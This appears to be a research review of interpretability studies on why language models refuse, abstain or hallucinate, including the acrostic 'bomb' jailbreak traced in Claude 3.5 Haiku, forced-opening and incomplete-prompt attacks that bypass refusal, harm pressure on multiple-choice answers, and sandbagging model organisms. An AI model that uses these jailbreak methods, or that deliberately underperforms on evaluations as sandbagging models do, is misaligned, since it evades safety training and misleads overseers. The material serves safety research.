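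The study's ablations show that the components' labels should not be read too literally. As expected, removing the abstaining components mostly produced new answers, with 17.1% of decisions changing from abstaining to answering and 7.8% changing the other way. But removing the answering components also mostly produced new answers, with 31.7% of decisions changing to answering and 3.4% to abstaining. The gates had selected these components because they contributed more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, so removing them damaged the model's ability to tell the two apart. The study gives good evidence of competition in many models, but it does not show that one group of components inhibits the other.

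Steering experiments provide causal evidence, but they don't identify a circuit. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, made pairs of questions that differed in one phrase, such as the title of a real novel and that of an invented one. They used 64 pairs to compute a direction for missing knowledge in Qwen3-4B. Adding this direction in the middle layers made the model abstain more often, and subtracting it made the model abstain less often, while random vectors had no effect. Subtracting their direction for harmful requests could also reduce abstention. In one case, the model originally said it recalled no character by the name in the question, but after this intervention it credited the role to a nonexistent actress. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, likewise found that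 the two kinds of refusal share a large component.

Such directions may represent less than their names suggest. In Qwen3-1.7B, refusals for lack of knowledge nearly always opened with a phrase about the model's knowledge cutoff. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) concludes that a probe for these refusals was largely detecting the opening words the model was about to write.

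### Familiarity is not knowledge

Brzezinka's results suggest that the Karpathy error reflects a common gap between recognising a name and knowing facts about the person. The smallest Polish model described none of 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts, and the largest described 19, or 33 under a more lenient standard, though both recognised the names. No method consistently separated the models' correct answers about famous athletes from their false ones, which was much harder than separating famous names from invented ones. If recognising a name overrides a model's default of declining to answer, the model will therefore sometimes answer without knowing the facts.

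The wrong answer in the Karpathy case is also typical. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that models' false answers tend to be better known than the true ones, or to appear often alongside the subject of the question. But in questions about scientists, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found fewer hallucinations when the wrong candidate was more famous (17% against 34% in one setting of a Claude model). Models probably store more facts about famous people, so the risk of hallucination is greatest when a model recognizes a name well but stores few facts about the person.

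Models can also say they do not know when they could have answered correctly. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) repeated the questions on which models had chosen "Unknown", this time without that option. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, which shows that they had abstained on some questions they could answer. But they would get the same score if they knew about a third of the answers and guessed the rest, so many of the abstentions may have been justified.

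Whether a false answer could be a lie depends partly on whether the model had the true one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes confabulation, in which a model gets a fact wrong however the question is worded, from semantic illusion, in which it gets the fact wrong but can also give the right answer to the same question or an equivalent one. Lindsey and colleagues treat the Karpathy answer as a case of missing knowledge. If they are right, the model had no true answer to conceal, so its answer was not a knowing falsehood. Asking for Karpathy's papers in several ways would test that assumption.

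## Why can a model start a harmful answer and refuse only at the next sentence?

Claude 3.5 Haiku declined in the first words of its reply when asked about the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, but in the word-puzzle case it began to comply and refused only after a full stop. Lindsey and colleagues traced the word-puzzle response token by token, so we can ask at each position whether a refusal pathway was active but outweighed, or not yet active.

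The user's message contained a four-word phrase whose initials spell "bomb". It asked the model to put the initials together, say how to make what they spelled, and answer immediately without thinking step by step. The model wrote the word, began its next sentence with "To make a bomb," and named some ingredients, then refused in a sentence that began with "However".

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model directly how to make a bomb, and it refused at once. In the attribution graph for "I", the first word of this refusal, the word "bomb" activated features for bombs and weapons. Together with the word "make", these activated "making a bomb" features. Those activated features for dangerous weapon requests, which in turn activated the "harmful request" and refusal features. The researchers express feature activity in the puzzle case as a percentage of its level in this direct refusal.

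### Writing the word before recognising the request

The model assembled the hidden word letter by letter. In the graph for that token, features for the separate initials each raised the logits of outputs with the right letter in the right place, and the correct word scored highest because several of these features supported it. Oddly, the features for the last letter did not help the correct word. This is consistent with the model's errors, since it almost always got the first three letters right but made a mistake after them about 10% of the time.

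A few features related to harm or refusal were already active at this stage, but they were either weak (about 2% of baseline) or not specific to dangerous requests.

Once the model had written the word, features for bombs and explosives activated, but it still gave a probability of 87% to "To", the start of its compliant sentence. The two most plausible harm or refusal features that Lindsey and colleagues could find on the spelled word reached only about 30% and 10% of baseline. The graphs showed no strong pathway towards refusal. "To" came from features for a request for instructions, and "make a bomb" came mostly from copying and grammar.

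The researchers suspected that the model had represented "bomb" and "the user wants instructions" without combining them, which would have required attention heads to bring together information from different positions in the text. To test this, they activated one of the "make a bomb" features on the spelled word, at ten times the level it reached a few tokens later. The "harmful request" features rose from 3% to 70% of baseline, and the probability of "I" rose to 85%. They also tried features that respond to the word "bomb" in more general contexts. One of these, at fifty times its usual activity, raised the "harmful request" features only to 22% of baseline and the probability of "I" only to 6%.

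The second result is a useful control because it shows that strongly steering the model towards the topic of bombs is not enough to make it refuse. Still, a tenfold activation is far outside what the model produces by itself. The experiment shows that a representation of bomb-making would have been sufficient for a refusal at that point, but not that its absence was the only reason the model complied.

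### Two possible continuations after the comma

The model supplied the missing combination when it restated the request in its own words. Both "making a bomb" features from the direct refusal were active at roughly 80% of baseline on the word "bomb" in "To make a bomb,". The graph for the next token contains two pathways. One runs from the request for instructions to features for giving a recipe, and then to the next word of the explanation. The other runs from the "making a bomb" features through "harmful request" and refusal features to "I".

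This is the point at which the model gave "I" a probability of about 5%. If we treat the choice as one between two outcomes, refusing and continuing, the gap between their logits is

log(0.95 / 0.05) = log 19 ≈ 2.9

The model spreads the other 95% over several tokens, so 2.9 is the lead of all of them combined, and the most likely single token leads by somewhat less. An overview figure in the same study gives the chance of an early refusal as 7%, which would make the combined lead about 2.6.

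A small change to the prompt can close a gap of this size. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced one word of the puzzle phrase with another that starts with the same letter, the model refused with high probability at this same point. If "high" means 80%, the replacement moved the gap by more than four units, even though it had no bearing on how dangerous the request was. We would not expect such a shift if the model had a stable preference for finishing explanations over refusing harmful requests.

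At the comma, the researchers measured next-token probabilities and the activity of some features. They inferred from these measurements and a partial graph that two tendencies were competing. This inference is reasonable because the graph shows pathways to incompatible tokens at the same position in the same forward pass. But the interventions they report were on the spelled word and at the full stop, so they did not test whether weakening one pathway at the comma would have favoured the other.

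The next word was a verb that committed the model a little further. Even so, about 30% of completions from there turned away from the request, for example by referring to certain chemicals in general terms and adding that the model would not give specifics. The rise from 5% to 30% is partly an effect of counting, because the first figure is the probability of one token and the second is a share of whole completions. If nearly all the responses that did not refuse at the comma went on to the same verb, the chance of turning away before naming the first ingredient was about

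0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30 ≈ 0.34

or one in three. Being in the middle of a sentence did not by itself prevent a refusal, then. The model could still decline if the grammar offered a way to do it, such as a clause beginning "which I cannot".

That changed once the model had named a specific ingredient. The researchers examined the plausible next tokens at each position by hand and found that the model was very likely to keep listing ingredients until the end of the sentence or clause. The probability of continuing the list was above 99% at several positions and above 99.9% at one. Refusal therefore had at most a 1% chance at those positions, which means a logit gap between continuing and refusing of at least 4.6, and at least 6.9 at the most extreme position.

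Lindsey and colleagues attribute the delayed refusal to self-consistency and English grammar. The probabilities fit that explanation, but they would look the same if the refusal pathway had faded after the comma. None of the interventions tests the overview figure's further claim that the refusal features promoted ending the sentence so that a refusal could begin, but failed because ending it there would have been ungrammatical.

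### What the full stop changes

After the full stop, the model's most likely next token was "However", at 59%, compared with 12% for "I". In the graph, two groups of features together supported "However". The "harmful request" features took their input from the "making a bomb" features on the model's own earlier words, while the "new sentence" features are active on full stops and similar boundaries. Contrasting words often come at the start of a sentence, so the "new sentence" features may have allowed an already active refusal pathway to change the output.

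The two likely ways of refusing also competed. A group of refusal features lowered the logit of "However" and raised that of "I", favouring a direct refusal. As in the bleach example, refusal features worked against another cautious response.

To find out what the "new sentence" features do, Lindsey and colleagues set their activity to zero, a milder intervention than the negative multiples they used in the bleach example. They did this in two ways, with opposite results:

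- With every attention head's pattern frozen at its original values, "However" fell to 7% and "I" rose to 81%. The model refused directly.
- With the attention patterns free to respond to the change, the model gave 98% to "then" and went on with the instructions.

With attention frozen, removing the "new sentence" features moved "However" from about 1.6 logits ahead of "I" to about 2.4 behind. The features had supported a contrasting word, and without them the direct form of refusal became more likely. This agrees with the graph, which also treats attention as fixed. If the frozen result captured the features' full effect, they would affect only the wording of the refusal.

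The other result shows that they also affect whether the model refuses at all, by changing which tokens attention heads attend to. The researchers acknowledge that their graphs do not include this key mechanism.

The model wrote "then" in lower case directly after a full stop, as if continuing an unfinished sentence. With the "new sentence" features off, later heads may have stopped treating the sentence as finished, so the model carried on with its list. In that case, the features gave the rest of the network information about the kind of position it was at, and refusal depended on that information. The same pair of results would be expected if the features instead released a refusal that was being held back.

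A method published four months later, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), could help to decide between them by explaining why a head attends to a given position. It treats each position's activation as a sum of features, so a head's attention score becomes a sum of terms, one for each pair of a query feature and a key feature, plus terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to capture. In a multiple-choice question, for example, Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend to options marked by a "correct answer" feature, and moving that feature to a wrong option changed the model's answer. The method could be applied at the full stop to show whether "new sentence" features direct heads towards the dangerous words earlier in the response. It would be less useful for explaining why heads did not attend to those words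 in mid-sentence, because the method does not yet include an automatic way to pick out important inhibitory effects.

Some evidence suggests that sentence boundaries matter beyond this one response. In a variant where Claude's answer contained no punctuation, the model was somewhat more likely to comply, although that change alters the task as well as the boundaries. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2026) found that in six open models, harmful content tended to come before the end of a sentence and refusals after it.

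### Pressure to continue a refusal

If grammar and consistency favour continuing whatever the model has begun, they should also keep a refusal going. Chen and Lindsey (2025) describe such a case in *Circuits Updates*, in notes they ask readers to treat as preliminary. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how to detect a bomb, writing "bomb" with spaces between the letters. The model answers this harmless question when the word is spelled normally. With the spaced letters, it refused, saying it did not give advice about "creating" explosives, although the question was about detecting them.

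In the graph for the word "creating", features for bombs combined with features for an assistant refusing. The model had already begun a refusal, so the sentence had to name something it would not do, and the available topics made bomb-making a plausible candidate. Strongly suppressing the refusal features at that point made the model write "bomb detection" instead, which accurately describes the question. Suppressing the features for saying "bomb" made it decline to identify or detect individuals, which Claude also refuses to do but which is unrelated to bombs.

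The tendency that kept the model listing ingredients in the puzzle case does not look like a preference for being helpful, since the same tendency made the model less helpful here. It supports whichever response has started. Anyone who calls the two sides of the puzzle case rival motives would have to explain why one of them can support either response, depending on the first few words.

The spaced letters also show that the account of recognition is incomplete. When Chen and Lindsey used spaced letters in a request to make a bomb, the model refused immediately, but they found no features specific to making bombs in the graph. Instead, the features for "bomb" fed directly into the "harmful request" features. So the model can refuse without the combination of "make" and "bomb" that seemed decisive in the puzzle case. The researchers traced the earliest "harmful request" features back mostly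 to error nodes, the replacement model's correction terms, which cannot be interpreted. They speculate that spaced-out letters resemble jailbreaks the model saw in training, but they found no direct evidence of this.

### Late recognition or a lost contest

A model may refuse late because it recognised the danger late, or because it recognised the danger early but competing pathways overrode the refusal pathway until the sentence ended. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, leans towards the second explanation. It attributes the behaviour partly to "a tension between grammatical coherence and safety mechanisms", and says the model recognised the dangerous request well before it was able to switch to refusing.

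The measurements suggest that late recognition explains most of the model's behaviour up to "To make a bomb,". The relevant features were weak, the graphs show no strong refusal pathway, and supplying the missing representation produced a refusal. From the comma onwards, recognition can no longer be the main obstacle to refusal, because the "making a bomb" features had reached 80% of the level at which the model refuses a direct request. The evidence favours competition between pathways only in the few tokens between the comma and the full stop.

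Even within that stretch, the refusal pathway may have been weak for a reason unrelated to the competing pathway. Weng and colleagues examined six Qwen models as they reasoned about harmful and harmless prompts. A probe could distinguish the two kinds of prompt at every position they sampled, though less well in the middle of the reasoning. But the MLP blocks contributed little to refusal a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Just before the first token of the answer, their contribution jumped to a median of 16.8 on the researchers' refusal score. With reasoning switched off, the median there was 13.9. In these models, the push towards refusal came mainly at the start of the answer, where refusals usually begin.

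If Claude works in a similar way, it produces little refusal mid-sentence, so grammar has little to suppress. The comparison is loose, because the models differ and a chain of thought is not a half-written answer. Claude's 5% at the comma also shows some push towards refusal there.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) provides evidence for both late recognition and the importance of position. Its method interrupts a harmful response with the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn, which restores the refusal. The model's activations at the marker separate harmful from harmless text more clearly when the marker comes later in the response, as we would expect if recognition grows as the model reads more of its own output. But the marker also creates a position where a new answer can start, so the refusal could equally return because the marker removes any pressure to finish the old answer.

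In the puzzle case, measuring the activity of the refusal features at each token between the comma and the full stop would help distinguish these explanations. If the activity stayed level while the chance of refusing fell from about a third to under 1%, the pathway that continued the sentence must have grown stronger. If the activity dropped after the first ingredient and returned at the full stop, the model was not suppressing a refusal during the list, and there was little competition between the pathways.

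## Does a started answer suppress refusal, or does ordinary text prediction carry on?

In the word-puzzle case, Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never switched to refusing once it was listing ingredients, but the measurements did not show whether anything was suppressing refusal. Researchers can test this more directly by starting the model's turn with a short affirmative phrase, letting the model continue, and examining or changing its activations as it does.

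A fall in the probability of refusal does not show which logit moved, as in the earlier example of "I" and "To". In passive continuation, the forced opening only raises the logits of complying tokens, and the model predicts what usually follows such an opening, as it would without any safety training. In active suppression, a form of inhibition, the started answer weakens the refusal pathway itself. Refusal pathways may also be barely active in the middle of an answer, leaving little to suppress.

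### Safety training and the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models. They took harmful answers to 330 requests and measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each position k:

D(k) = Σ p_chat(v) × log[p_chat(v) / p_base(v)]

The sum runs over every token v that could come next, and it is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. It was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted nearly the same words as a model with no safety training. As the researchers supplied more of the harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

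Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment and trace it to the training data. People who write example answers have no reason to begin a harmful one and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a half-written harmful answer.

They also tested the reverse, making the base models begin their answers with a refusing phrase. Without the phrase, the models gave harmful answers to 68.6% (Llama) and 85.4% (Gemma) of requests. With it, these rates fell to between 1% and 16%, depending on the phrase. A base model has no trained refusal to reactivate, so it presumably kept refusing because such text normally continues that way.

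All of this evidence is about outputs. The chat and base models would agree late in an answer either if no refusal signal formed there or if one formed but competing tokens far outweighed it.

### Why the model's reading of harm stays intact

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, examined the internals of four small open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, forcing the opening of the model's answer cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Yet harm scores from a probe on the last token of the prompt averaged 0.975 for the harmful requests the model now complied with, compared with 0.966 for refused requests and 0.055 for harmless ones.

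The model's architecture guarantees that a probe at the last prompt token gives the same score with and without the forced words. Each position attends only to itself and to earlier positions, and the forced words come after the prompt, so they cannot change the activations at that token. The intact score is therefore not evidence that the model's recognition of harm withstood the attack. Kwon makes the same point and does not count the score as a discovery.

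Besides informing a probe, the preserved activations can cause refusal. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) copied activations from harmful prompts into matched harmless ones, for example from a question about a bomb into one about a cake, and found that this could make the model refuse the harmless question. Across 40 pairs, the effect was strongest in the middle layers at the tokens just after the harmful word. Activations that can cause a refusal thus remain available to later positions while the model complies.

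The architecture alone does not determine whether a stronger reading of harm makes refusal more likely after a forced opening, so this has to be tested. The full-strength opening left too few refusals for a test, so Kwon used a less committal one, after which the model refused 41 requests and complied with 29. The harm score predicted which requests the model refused with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72, while prompt length and the number of alarming words did no better than chance. The sample is small, but it suggests that the reading of harm still favours refusal and that a strong opening outweighs it. Kwon describes refusal as "overpowered" but does not mean the word to specify a mechanism.

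### Where refusal can be restored

Kwon next added the harm direction back at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, over different parts of a response made up of the forced words and the next 18 tokens. Adding it over the first half brought refusal back to 42%, about the same as adding it throughout (41%). Adding it over the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength.

In a follow-up test, Kwon left the forced words alone and changed only the tokens that the model generated. At most 3% of refusals returned, so the intervention has to include the forced words at the start of the response. Some of the effect is not specific to the harm direction. In a related run at the same layer, the harm direction restored 48% of refusals, while random directions of the same size restored 14% on average, with one reaching 60%.

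Replacing the whole activation at the start of the response with an average from harmful prompts restored refusal to 100%, but so did the control, an average from harmless prompts. Kwon therefore discarded the result as general disruption of the continuation. Both averages came from the end of a prompt, where an answer normally begins, so both may have returned the model to the state in which it starts an answer. If so, the patch worked much like the marker that *Any-Depth Alignment* inserts to restore refusals.

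Transplanting the model's own refusing state was more specific. Kwon averaged the activations at the first generated tokens when the model refused normally, subtracted the average when it complied after a forced opening, and added the difference to the activations during new forced answers. On 100 requests not used to compute the difference, refusal rose to 74%. A random vector of the same size restored no refusals. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. The method also restored 69% of refusals in Phi-3-mini, a model from another family.

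This experiment shows that adding a refusing state at the start of the response is enough to produce refusal. It is weaker evidence about whether the forced opening suppressed refusal or the model was just continuing the text. Kwon recorded the state while the model was writing refusals, so it includes whatever goes with writing one, and adding it could produce refusal in either case.

### The base-model control

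If the forced words keep the answer going because later tokens attend to them, blocking that attention should weaken their effect. An attention head's weight on a position is proportional to e raised to a score. Kwon added ln(1 − λ) to the scores for the forced words, which multiplies their weights by 1 − λ, so λ = 1 blocks attention to them completely. Kwon applied the block only to the early generated tokens. For comparison, Kwon also blocked attention to other parts of the prompt that had received the same total attention, about 8%.

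In the chat version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, blocking attention to the forced words raised refusal from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% for the matched block. Blocking attention later in the response had almost no effect. The increase could mean the forced words had been suppressing refusal. To test this, Kwon repeated the experiment on base models, which had no safety training and so no trained refusal to suppress. The table gives the share of responses with harmful content.

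| Model | No block | Forced words blocked | Matched block elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chat | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 68% | 30% | 66% |

Harmful continuations also dropped sharply in the base models. Kwon concludes that the opening influences the model mostly through ordinary text prediction, and that a chat model falls back on refusal when that influence weakens. Results from the 7B chat model are consistent with this, since blocking removed the harmful content but did not increase refusals (20% with the block, 24% without).

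The base-model control rules out safety training as the source of this dependence on the opening. But a base model has no trained refusal to suppress, so the control cannot show whether the same attention also weakens a refusal pathway in a chat model. Passive continuation is the simpler explanation because it is enough to account for the harmful text in both kinds of model, but suppression in chat models remains possible.

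Kwon's nearest approach to a direct test was to follow the probabilities of refusing and complying tokens during the block, and compute

concentration = (rise in probability of refusing tokens) / (fall in probability of the complying token)

The share of compliance's lost probability that went to refusal was 0.24 in the chat model and 0.03 in the base model, so safety training had evidently left some tendency to refuse at these positions. The ratio would be the same whether a suppressed refusal was returning or the model was falling back on a trained habit. Kwon then let the effect of the block pass only through the MLPs, in every layer, at the early generated tokens. Compliance fell in both models, but almost none of the lost probability went to refusal in either, so the source of the chat model's larger shift toward refusal is still unexplained.

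One author ran these experiments, mostly on models far smaller than commercial assistants. The full set covers only Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini, and the base-model control covers only the Qwen family. The forced opening also suppressed refusal less in larger models, where refusal fell to 24% at 7 billion parameters and 15% at 14 billion.

Kwon counted refusals by matching a list of phrases, so an evasive answer would count as compliance. Such errors probably do not explain the main results. In a sample of 50 responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 45 of the 48 that did not refuse contained coherent harmful content. A separate automatic score for such content also fell whenever refusals rose.

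### Evidence for active suppression

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a more active contest in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, where they studied a similar attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B. They removed attention heads one at a time, and called a head a safety head if removing it made harmful answers more common, or a continuation head if removing it made them less common. They then multiplied the output of three heads of one kind by five. In Llama, on one set of requests, amplifying safety heads cut harmful answers from 16% to 4.4%, and amplifying continuation heads raised them to 64.2%.

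Deng and colleagues attribute the attack's success to a conflict between a drive to continue and the model's safety training. The two groups of heads clearly have opposite effects on the outcome, although the researchers defined the groups by those effects. But the groups could produce these effects by promoting different tokens, without either weakening the other. If the same continuation heads played this role in a base model, that would suggest they serve general text prediction.

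Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) offer stronger evidence in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* because they tracked an estimate of the refusal signal itself. They trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it throughout the chains of thought of several reasoning models. In models with poor safety records, the probe's score stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then dropped sharply at the fixed closing tokens just before the answer. A few attention heads lowered the score at that point. Removing 3% of these heads reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%.

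Something in those models lowers a signal that predicts refusal, but it may not be a mechanism that specifically targets refusal. By the end of its reasoning, the model may have written out a plan to comply. Attention heads that use this plan to help predict the answer would lower a refusal score as a side effect. Yin and colleagues also found that cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common, which fits both this explanation and their own.

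Some reasoning models are distilled, meaning they are trained on the written reasoning of a stronger "teacher" model. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports that subtle differences in the first sentence of such a model's reasoning can fully determine whether it refuses. The same patterns carry over between models distilled from the same teacher. The models probably learned from the teacher's text which openings lead to refusal and which lead to an answer.

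Yang and colleagues found that a token's position also matters. They trained a single artificial token to make an 8-billion-parameter distilled model safer. Placed at the start of the response, the token cut the rate of unsafe answers on one benchmark from 37.3% to 2.2%. With a token trained the same way but placed before the prompt, the rate was 41.9%.

The multiple-choice experiments of Epifantsev and colleagues help distinguish a suppressed refusal signal from one that never forms. Instructing Llama-3.1-8B to reply with a single letter was enough to cut the probability of "I" from about 0.5 to 0.05 on questions it usually refused. The refusal signal was also weaker. At layer 11, the activations' cosine similarity to the refusal direction was about 0.035 for multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.11 to 0.12 for the same questions in open form and about 0.03 for harmless prompts.

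They conclude that selecting an answer suppresses refusal, because ablating the heads that promote the answer letters made "I" more likely. But those heads are in layers 24 to 31, and the refusal signal was already weak at layer 11. Later layers cannot affect earlier ones within a forward pass, so these heads did not cause the weakness. They may compete with the weak signal that remains, but most of the effect seems to come from the signal never building up.

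### Learning to refuse in mid-sentence

If models continue a started answer because of how they learned to predict text, further training should be able to change that. Kim, Park and Choi (2025) test this in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Language Models*, a workshop paper from KAIST. They gave models 210 harmful questions, either complete or with an unfinished sentence that began an answer.

The chat version of Llama-3.1-8B produced harmful content for about 9% of complete questions and for 67% of questions in the more effective of two unfinished forms. In 26% of all replies to that form, it produced harmful content and then refused. Given the same form, the version without instruction tuning produced harmful content for 73% and went on to refuse in only 3%. Safety training barely changed how often the model completed the harmful sentence, but made it much more likely to refuse afterwards.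 We would expect this if the chat model continues an unfinished sentence much as its base model does.

Kim and colleagues also found neurons that are active just before a sentence ends. Reducing their activity to a quarter made refusals rarer, and doubling it made refusals more common. As with Claude's "new sentence" features, refusal seems to depend partly on reaching the end of a sentence. But the researchers could not make a model break off mid-sentence by changing these neurons.

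Further training can make a chat model much less likely to write harmful content before refusing. Researchers trained the chat model on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, then tested it on unfinished questions. When the training requests were complete, the model still wrote harmful content for 43% of the unfinished questions, though it nearly always refused afterwards. When the training requests were themselves unfinished, it did so for only 1%. The model can therefore refuse in mid-sentence despite the grammar, and the usual delay reflects what it has learned to do with unfinished text. Qi and colleagues had earlier trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn to refusal, which often made it more resistant to attacks of this kind.

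*ShallowDefend* (2026) moves the decision to a separate token, which the model writes after assessing the request and before replying. Safety training changed the model's predictions mostly around this token rather than in the first few tokens. When the researchers overwrote the decision token, the reply became safer or less safe to match, so the model was still continuing from the text already written.

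## Can refusal features make a model give an answer it represents as wrong?

A forced opening can lead a model to give a harmful answer that it would normally refuse to give. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shows the opposite failure, in which refusal features interfere with an answer that the model still gives. If a user states a harmful purpose and then asks a multiple-choice question, the model picks an option, but often the wrong one. In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) call this effect harm pressure and trace much of it to a single refusal feature. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

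Their dataset has 129 two-option questions, each paired with a statement of harmful intent. In an invented example, a user says they want to hurt a neighbour's dog and asks which is poisonous to dogs, carrots or chocolate. The model answered all 129 questions correctly without the statements, but only 62 (48.1%) with them. The user's purpose doesn't change which answer is true, so the researchers looked for the point in the computation where the model lost the right answer.

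### How the model normally selects an option

Kamath and colleagues found attention heads that attend to whichever option carries a "correct answer" feature. Goel and colleagues start from these heads, which they call answer selection heads. The heads copy the letter of that option forward. A fixed bias makes them favour correct answers at all times, and they do so more strongly when query features indicate that the model is about to give a multiple-choice answer.

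This process could fail in several places under harm pressure. The model might represent the wrong option as correct. It might select the right option and reverse the choice later, or something might stop the heads from attending to the right option.

### Where the model loses the right answer

Goel and colleagues tested whether the model still represented the right option as correct by comparing the total activity of the "correct answer" feature over the two options. The feature's activity over the right option fell when they added the harmful statement, but it was still higher than its activity over the wrong option in about 93% of cases. This comparison is more informative than Kwon's harm probe because the harmful statement comes before the options and could have changed the feature's activity on them, whereas the forced opening could not have changed the probe's score.

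The feature favoured the wrong option on about nine questions. Even if the model got all nine wrong, the feature favoured the right option for about 58 of its 67 wrong answers. By this test, the model gave those answers while representing them as wrong. The Karpathy answer differs because the model seems to have lacked the fact.

The test depends on how well the correct-answer feature tracks what the model represents as true. A LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, argues that models must have another way to answer multiple-choice questions. For example, when asked which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, a model cannot mark the first option as correct before it has read the second. The post also reports that Llama 3 models answered well even when the question came after the options, so that no option could be marked as correct as the model read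 it. Nearly the same attention heads contributed most to the answer in either order. The same heads might serve two mechanisms, and Kamath and colleagues did change Claude's answers by moving the feature. Still, the feature is one sign of what the model represents as true, and the model may have others.

Next, Goel and colleagues checked whether the answer selection heads still attended to the right option, which would mean that a later step, such as the last MLP, had flipped the answer. The heads often attended more to the wrong option and copied its letter forward, so the researchers conclude that the failure happens in attention rather than in a later step.

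A late flip can occur in other models. *How Language Models Learn to Deceive* studied Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-3B after training them to sandbag (deliberately underperform on evaluations). Attention heads detected that the model was being evaluated, and MLP layers then read the correct answer from the residual stream and suppressed it. Individual neurons specialised by letter, for example lowering the logit of "B" when "B" was correct. Ablating three MLP layers raised accuracy on evaluations by 79 percentage points. Goel and colleagues found no mechanism in Claude that used the correct answer in order to avoid it.

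They instead found interference in the heads' attention scores. The usual positive interaction was still present, but refusal features on the query side also interacted negatively with harm-detection features on the key side. One refusal feature stood out, which they named "refuse and redirect" because, in ordinary text, it is most active where an assistant detects harm in a request and offers an alternative.

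They measured how strongly it interacts with harm detection in a typical answer selection head by comparing that pair with 1,000 random pairs of features. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the mean, and its interaction with the "correct answer" features was negligible. The 3.4 figure is modest evidence by itself, because a large dictionary contains so many pairs that many unrelated ones would be as extreme.

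A negative interaction with harm can favour the wrong option only if it affects the two options unequally. As an invented example, suppose a head's score is 4 for the right option and 1 for the wrong one. Attention is proportional to e raised to the score, so the right option gets e³, or about 20, times as much. If harm detection subtracts 2 from both scores, that ratio stays the same. If it subtracts 4 from the right option and 0.5 from the wrong one, the scores become 0 and 0.5, and the wrong option gets about 1.6 times as much attention. In the example about the dog, we expect the subtraction to be larger for chocolate, which is both the correct answer and the dangerous one.

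### Changing the refusal and harm features

Goel and colleagues then suppressed the "refuse and redirect" feature by steering against it, and accuracy rose from 48.1% to 93%. They got the same result when they steered only the queries of some middle-layer attention heads. This narrower test is the study's best evidence, because it shows that the feature acts through attention. Attention to the correct option also increased substantially.

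The restored accuracy happens to equal the share of questions on which the "correct answer" feature favoured the right option. Checking each question would show whether the remaining errors fall on the same nine or so questions where the feature favoured a wrong option. If they do, then removing the interference lets the heads follow the feature even when it is wrong.

They also steered the harm-detection feature upwards on the wrong option, so that the model represented it as more harmful, and accuracy rose to 81%. The model therefore tends to avoid whichever option it represents as harmful, including when this leads it to the correct answer.

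The reverse intervention, suppressing the harm-detection feature on the right option, should also have worked, but it did not consistently restore accuracy. Goel and colleagues suggest that many features and layers may contribute to harm detection, so removing one leaves the others in place. In support of this, the intervention that raised accuracy to 81% required steering at earlier and more layers than suppressing "refuse and redirect" did. They also found that error terms, the part of the activations that their features fail to capture, interact with the "refuse and redirect" feature in ways they have not explained, so their account of the mechanism is incomplete.

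Work on sandbagging offers a possible explanation for the asymmetry. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, prompted or trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer science questions wrongly under certain conditions, such as when a password was missing. At each layer they computed a direction v, of length 1, from the mean sandbagging activation to the mean honest one. They then applied

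h ← h + (t − h·v)v

at a single layer, where t is the average honest value along v. This sets one coordinate of the activation to its honest value and leaves the rest alone.

In 28 of 33 runs with prompted, fine-tuned or reinforcement-trained sandbagging, the edit restored at least 70% of the lost accuracy, and the median recovery was 96%. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the layer at which the edit is made. In their explanation, early layers write a sandbagging signal, and a later layer reads it and determines the answer. If the edit is made too early, later layers write the signal again, and if it is made too late, the answer is already determined. In one Llama-3-8B run, the writing of the signal peaked at layer 15, the answer was determined near layer 22, and the edit worked at layers 11 to 19.

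If Claude's layers write harm signals one after another, suppressing one feature on the right option could fail for the same reason as an early edit. "Refuse and redirect" would be easier to disable because it acts close to where the heads make their selection. This is speculative, since Tan and colleagues leave refusal to future work. Their single-layer edit also failed at every layer in models retrained so that a whole band of layers rewrote the activations, with a median recovery of 2%.

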